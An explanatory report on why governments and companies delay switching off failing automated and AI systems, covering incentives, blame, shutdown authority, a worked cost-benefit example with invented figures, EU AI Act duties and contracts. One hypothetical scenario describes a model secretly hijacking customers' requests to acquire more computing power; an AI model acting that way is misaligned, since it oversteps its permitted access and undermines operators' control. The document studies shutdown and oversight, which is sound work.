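A shop with a well-designed flag needs only about a minute to stop its chatbot from issuing refunds, but someone must first decide to use the flag, and that decision can take much longer. New York could have taken the MyCity chatbot off its website at any time, but it waited 22 months.

Organisations rarely explain why they waited, so much of the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from two studies of automated systems used by governments and companies. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 systems that people had campaigned against, 24 of which had been abandoned by at least one organisation. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) listed 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused,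 cancelled or banned. Many of these systems scored or sorted people, for example to flag possible benefit fraud, and some were much simpler than a modern chatbot, but the organisations running them faced a similar choice about whether to switch them off.

### Revenue and rivals

O'Brien and colleagues point out that, besides losing income and customers, a company that withdraws a model can damage its reputation by breaking other products that depend on the model. It may also face legal trouble if its contracts don't clearly allow the withdrawal.

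These are predictions, and hardly any company has published what it lost by switching a feature off. The evidence that companies care about growth is better. OpenAI, for example, had a 2025 target for ChatGPT's daily users. A manager with a target like that has a personal reason to leave a popular feature running, even if it earns nothing directly.

Competition can make this worse. A careful company that withdraws its model loses customers to a less careful rival, at least until the rival has an incident of its own. O'Brien and colleagues also worry about models that anyone can download. If one soon matches a model that a company has withdrawn, the danger returns and the company has lost money for little lasting benefit. This is a serious problem when the model could help someone build a weapon, but it hardly applies to a phone feature that produces false headlines, because that harm comes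 from the company's own product.

Competition doesn't always keep a company from pausing, as OpenAI's training pauses showed. One proposal in O'Brien and colleagues' paper would reduce the financial loss from such decisions. AI companies could form a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do to share the risk of very large losses, so that a member forced to withdraw a model would recover part of its losses. The club would need strict rules, because a company that took fewer precautions would probably claim more often.

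### Promises, past spending and blame

An organisation that has made public claims about how useful its AI will be has to retract some of those claims when it switches the AI off. Many organisations are also still waiting for the benefits. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 of them in 2026 (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Only 22% said the return on AI had met or exceeded their expectations, 20% reported a limited return so far, and 45% said they didn't know or that it was too early to tell. Keith Bloomfield-DeWeese, a manager at ISACA, described "enormous pressure on organizations to show that AI is paying off".

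ISACA didn't report whether this pressure had kept any faulty system running, so the connection is a plausible guess. Organisations can still reverse their plans, as Commonwealth Bank did with its job cuts, but the bank had to answer to a union and a tribunal.

Sunk cost, money an organisation has already spent and can't recover, is harder to detect. It shouldn't affect the decision, because the money is gone either way, but people often feel that switching something off wastes what they paid for it. New York kept upgrading its chatbot after paying to build it. That could be sunk-cost thinking, or officials may have expected the bot to improve. The mayor who removed it hadn't approved the original spending.

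Officials probably kept some public systems running more for the savings they still hoped for than because of the money they had already spent. Australia's "Robodebt" system, which matched records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, ran for nearly four years. Michigan used a similar system, MiDAS, to accuse people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Redden and colleagues found that both continued for years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges that made the damage clear. Both governments also expected the accused to prove their innocence, so a false accusation had little consequence for the agency unless the person had the time and energy to fight it.

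Fear of blame can delay a decision too. Johnson and colleagues found that some organisations first tried to discredit the evidence of harm, and that many later withdrew their denials. When an Instagram user described a harmful conversation with Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, NEDA's vice-president of communications accused her of lying. After other users objected, the vice-president deleted the comment and retracted it. NEDA removed Tessa so quickly that the denial can't have delayed it much, but another organisation that has called its critics liars may take longer to admit they were right.

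Twitter, by contrast, immediately acknowledged the concern in 2020 when users suspected that its photo-cropping tool was racially biased, and it later stopped using the tool. According to Johnson and colleagues, organisations that accepted criticism at once could act faster. That may be partly because organisations already willing to act found it easier to accept the criticism.

Admitting a fault can also invite claims for compensation. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people after an algorithm cut their home care, while hundreds of others in the same position received nothing. An organisation that fears such claims has a reason to describe a switch-off as, say, an upgrade or the end of a test. Few of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied said publicly why they had abandoned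 a system.

### Who may switch it off

Even an organisation that wants to switch off a failing feature may not know who is allowed to do it. ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reported that 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought it could do so within 60 minutes and 7% thought it would take longer. Among European respondents, 59% didn't know and 21% said half an hour or less, according to ISACA.

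Some of the confident answers may be wrong. ISACA's *The AI security gap* reports that only 12% of respondents had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. So well over half of the 32% who expected to halt a system within an hour must have lacked such a process. OpenAI had an automatic shutdown for its training runs, but it failed in September 2026.

When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the head of technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% didn't know. Being responsible for harm is different from having the authority to stop it. A board can answer for a decision afterwards, but it is unlikely to be available to make one at night or on a weekend.

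The poll counted individuals rather than organisations, and an auditor may not know what the engineer on call could do. ISACA also sells AI training, so it benefits if employers think their staff are unprepared. Still, one would expect security and audit staff to know about a shutdown plan, and a plan they have never heard of probably won't work well in an emergency.

When authority is unclear, switching off a feature is also risky for whoever decides to do it. An engineer who switches off a healthy feature by mistake is easy to blame, but the blame for leaving a faulty one on usually falls on several people. A written rule can reduce this risk by naming who may act and on what evidence. It should also protect anyone who raises a false alarm on reasonable grounds.

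### The value of a switch-off, and who receives it

A simple formula shows why a company might refuse to switch off a feature even when doing so would be worthwhile overall:

Net benefit = T(p·h − q·v) − R

T is the number of hours until engineers fix the fault. The harm per hour is h, and the feature's value per hour is v. A measure removes a share p of the harm and a share q of the value. R is the one-off cost of the measure, such as refunds and staff time. Leaving the feature alone has a net benefit of zero.

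Suppose a faulty feature does $40,000 of harm an hour, brings in $10,000 an hour and will take 24 hours to fix. Switching it off removes all the harm and all the value, so p and q are both 1. The organisation gains $30,000 an hour, or $720,000 over the day. If switching it off has a one-off cost of $200,000, the net benefit is $520,000.

Now suppose the company bears only a fifth of the harm, through complaints and refunds, while other people bear the rest. Switching the feature off saves the company $8,000 an hour, but it still gives up $10,000 an hour. Over the day it loses $48,000 plus the one-off cost of $200,000, a total of $248,000.

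The table also includes a partial restriction, a filter that costs $20,000 and removes only a fifth of the feature's value. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Harm removed | Value removed | One-off cost | Net benefit, counting all the harm | Net benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full switch-off | 100% | 100% | $200,000 | $520,000 | −$248,000 |
| Good filter | 70% | 20% | $20,000 | $604,000 | $66,400 |
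| Weak filter | 50% | 20% | $20,000 | $412,000 | $28,000 |

The company prefers either filter to a full switch-off. Everyone else should also prefer the good filter, because it achieves more overall than a full switch-off and costs much less. A full switch-off would be $108,000 better overall than the weak filter, but the company still gains by choosing the filter. In this example, a filter has to remove about 61% of the harm to be the better choice overall. In the first hour, a company can't easily measure how much of the harm its filter removes, and it has a financial reason to be optimistic.

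A full switch-off would lose the company money unless it bore at least about 46% of the harm. Press coverage can raise that share quickly, because harm to other people then damages the company's reputation. This may be one reason so many switch-offs follow a news story, and why xAI acted faster on Grok's antisemitic replies than on the photos it edited.

In practice, nobody knows at the start how long a repair will take, and some harms, such as a sexualised picture of a child, have no sensible price. The calculation also treats all the lost value as the company's loss. If users would bear part of it, the company has less reason to hesitate to switch the feature off than the table suggests.

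### The case for a narrower restriction

A full switch-off can itself do harm, most clearly to people who depend on the feature. O'Brien and colleagues give this as a reason for developers to have a range of restrictions available. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts, and some people use the extra capacity to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, which slows the campaign and lets ambulance dispatchers keep a tool they need.

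The risk of a false alarm is another reason to start with a gentler response. If there is an even chance that the feature in the example is harmless, the expected benefit of a full switch-off falls from $520,000 to $40,000. The expected benefit of the good filter is still $268,000, because the company loses much less if the alarm is false. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. A company that can only turn a feature fully on or off may wait too long to turn it off.

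Another argument for leaving a feature on is that switching it off can hide the cause of the incident. In O'Brien and colleagues' overnight scenario, the security team suspects a hack because the few customers still connected keep receiving strange answers about biology. Without any live traffic, the team might have taken much longer to suspect one.

But the scenario also contains a good objection to leaving the feature on. The team later discovers that the model had been hijacking customers' requests to get more computing power, so every hour of live traffic gave it more. If the operator has kept logs, engineers can often replay old requests on an isolated copy of the model instead. Some faults appear only in real use, and it would be better to study those with a small group of informed volunteers than with unsuspecting customers.

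A long absence may also make users slower to trust a feature again. This is the weakest of the arguments, because in these cases any loss of trust could also come from the original failure. Apple's news summaries returned after a long absence without much public complaint, while Drift's owner phased out Drift after a short absence.

A narrow restriction is a poor choice if users can easily get round it, as they did with the limits on Google Earth's image tool and Grok. The same is true if the operator can't tell which part of the system is at fault, or if the harm is severe and irreversible. In these cases, the operator should switch off more than it thinks necessary and restore the safe parts later. The case for keeping a feature is also weak when people have a good substitute, as MyCity's users did.

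Sometimes people object to the feature itself, so improving it would not satisfy them. Tenants in Brooklyn, for example, opposed their landlord's plan for facial recognition, and a more accurate system would not have changed their minds. By contrast, Johnson and colleagues describe flaws in a tool used in several hundred US hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, rebuilt the tool with different inputs and a different target, which was sensible because hospitals do want to predict sepsis.

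A narrow restriction usually suits the company too, so its managers may be too easily persuaded by the arguments for it. They can guard against this by deciding in advance to switch off the whole feature if tests don't show within, say, six hours that the restriction is working.

### What has ended failing systems

Redden and colleagues found 61 systems that public bodies had stopped, 31 of which had already been in use. Of those 31, 17 had attracted critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. Most of the 61 cases had several causes. The most common was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked, which played a part in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, press investigations in 24, and legal action in 19, including nine votes by city councils to ban a technology.

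These figures probably exaggerate the influence of journalists, since the researchers found many of the cases through press reports. The study also can't show what share of failing systems public bodies stop, because it left out those still running. Johnson and colleagues did include 16 systems still in use, but they chose their 40 cases for variety and good documentation, so the 24 abandoned systems don't mean that 60% of such campaigns succeed.

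Most of those 24 ended because the organisation chose to stop, and publicity could make it choose much sooner. Oregon had used an algorithm for four years to screen reports of child abuse when the Associated Press published a story about the tool. A US senator contacted the state about racial bias, and the state decided within two weeks to drop it.

Consumer products were shut down faster than systems that officials used on people who often didn't know about them. Chatbots and other stand-alone products were also easier to abandon than systems that other work depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to quickly train people to do the assessments.

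Going to court was slow and expensive. Arkansas used its home-care algorithm for about three years before a court ended it. In a similar case in Idaho, the lawyers for people who had lost care spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a new law banning a particular use takes far less time and money than fighting it under older laws. But a ban in one place may not stop the product elsewhere. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, its maker changed its name to Geolitica and still had contracts with dozens of other cities.

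An organisation can also set up a review that could give it a reason to stop before any scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked independent researchers to evaluate its trial of another crime-prediction system, PRECOBS, and their review informed its decision to drop it. Because the purpose of the trial was to decide whether to continue, the state could stop without anyone having to admit a failure.

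### The EU's duties to stop, correct and suspend

Three duties in the European Union's AI Act would make it harder to leave some failing systems on. They apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, public benefits and policing, as well as AI in certain regulated products. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, *Article 20* and *Article 26*. The Act calls the company supplying a system the provider and the organisation using it the deployer.

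| Article | Who must act | When | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Before supplying the system | Give the people overseeing it a way to override its output and to halt it safely, such as a stop button |
| 20 | Provider | As soon as it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and deployers |
| 26 | Deployer | When it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or basic rights | Tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use |

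Suppose a bank uses another company's AI to screen job applicants and notices that it rejects almost everyone over 50. Under Article 26, the bank would have to stop using it without waiting to learn why. The supplier would have more freedom under Article 20, because it could correct the system instead of withdrawing it. It would still have to act immediately and investigate the cause.

Article 14 requires a stop that leaves the system "in a safe state", which is harder than cutting the power. An agent moving money between two accounts could do damage if someone stopped it after it had emptied the first but before it had paid into the second.

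None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which made the first formal amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

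Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a company puts a high-risk system into use before the relevant date, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption means companies don't have to rebuild everything at once, but it may also discourage thorough repairs, since a large enough redesign would bring the whole system under the rules.

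The general chatbots and image tools in the earlier cases would mostly fall outside these three articles, but the ban on "nudification" systems, which is already in force, covers some of them. Under the ban, providers are expected to correct misuse that they observe or that people report, including ways of getting round their safeguards. A company that knowingly leaves such a gap open is therefore taking a legal risk.

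The amendments also strengthen the EU's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly. It can order a company to comply, fine it, and add a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Penalties like these can make it cheaper to switch a feature off than to leave it on. In the example with the weak filter, switching the feature off completely left the company $276,000 worse off than using the filter. A $3 million fine for leaving the feature on would outweigh that difference if the company thought it had at least a 10% chance of paying it.

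### Voluntary guidance and contracts

O'Brien and colleagues note that in the United States, NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk covers plans to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results don't match their intended use. This test is helpful because a shop could apply it to a chatbot that had started refunding orders from years ago without first proving serious harm or finding the cause. But NIST can't fine a company that ignores the guidance, so the guidance's influence depends on whether managers, customers and courts take it seriously.

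Contracts can make a switch-off easier or harder. Many service contracts promise that a product will be available for a minimum share of the time. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a supplier that turned off a dangerous model for a day would break it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies, so that developers don't feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back too early. They also suggest setting compensation in advance, such as credits for individual subscribers and money for businesses that lose income.

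The exception needs careful wording, because a supplier that can withdraw a model just by mentioning safety could do so to drop an old product that costs too much to run. A customer could reasonably ask for a written reason, as much notice as the danger allows and a date for reviewing the decision.

O'Brien and colleagues also want contracts to require customers to maintain fallbacks, especially customers that run critical services. They acknowledge that some will agree to this and then neglect it. A hospital that promised to keep a manual process may find during a shutdown that nobody remembers how to use it, and the contract won't help the patients even if it protects the supplier from a claim.

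A supplier that bears none of the cost has little reason to act. When the Arkansas home-care case ended, the state paid the whole settlement, and interRAI, which had developed the algorithm, paid nothing. Johnson and colleagues argue that suppliers should share the liability, because otherwise they can lose one customer and keep selling the same system to others.
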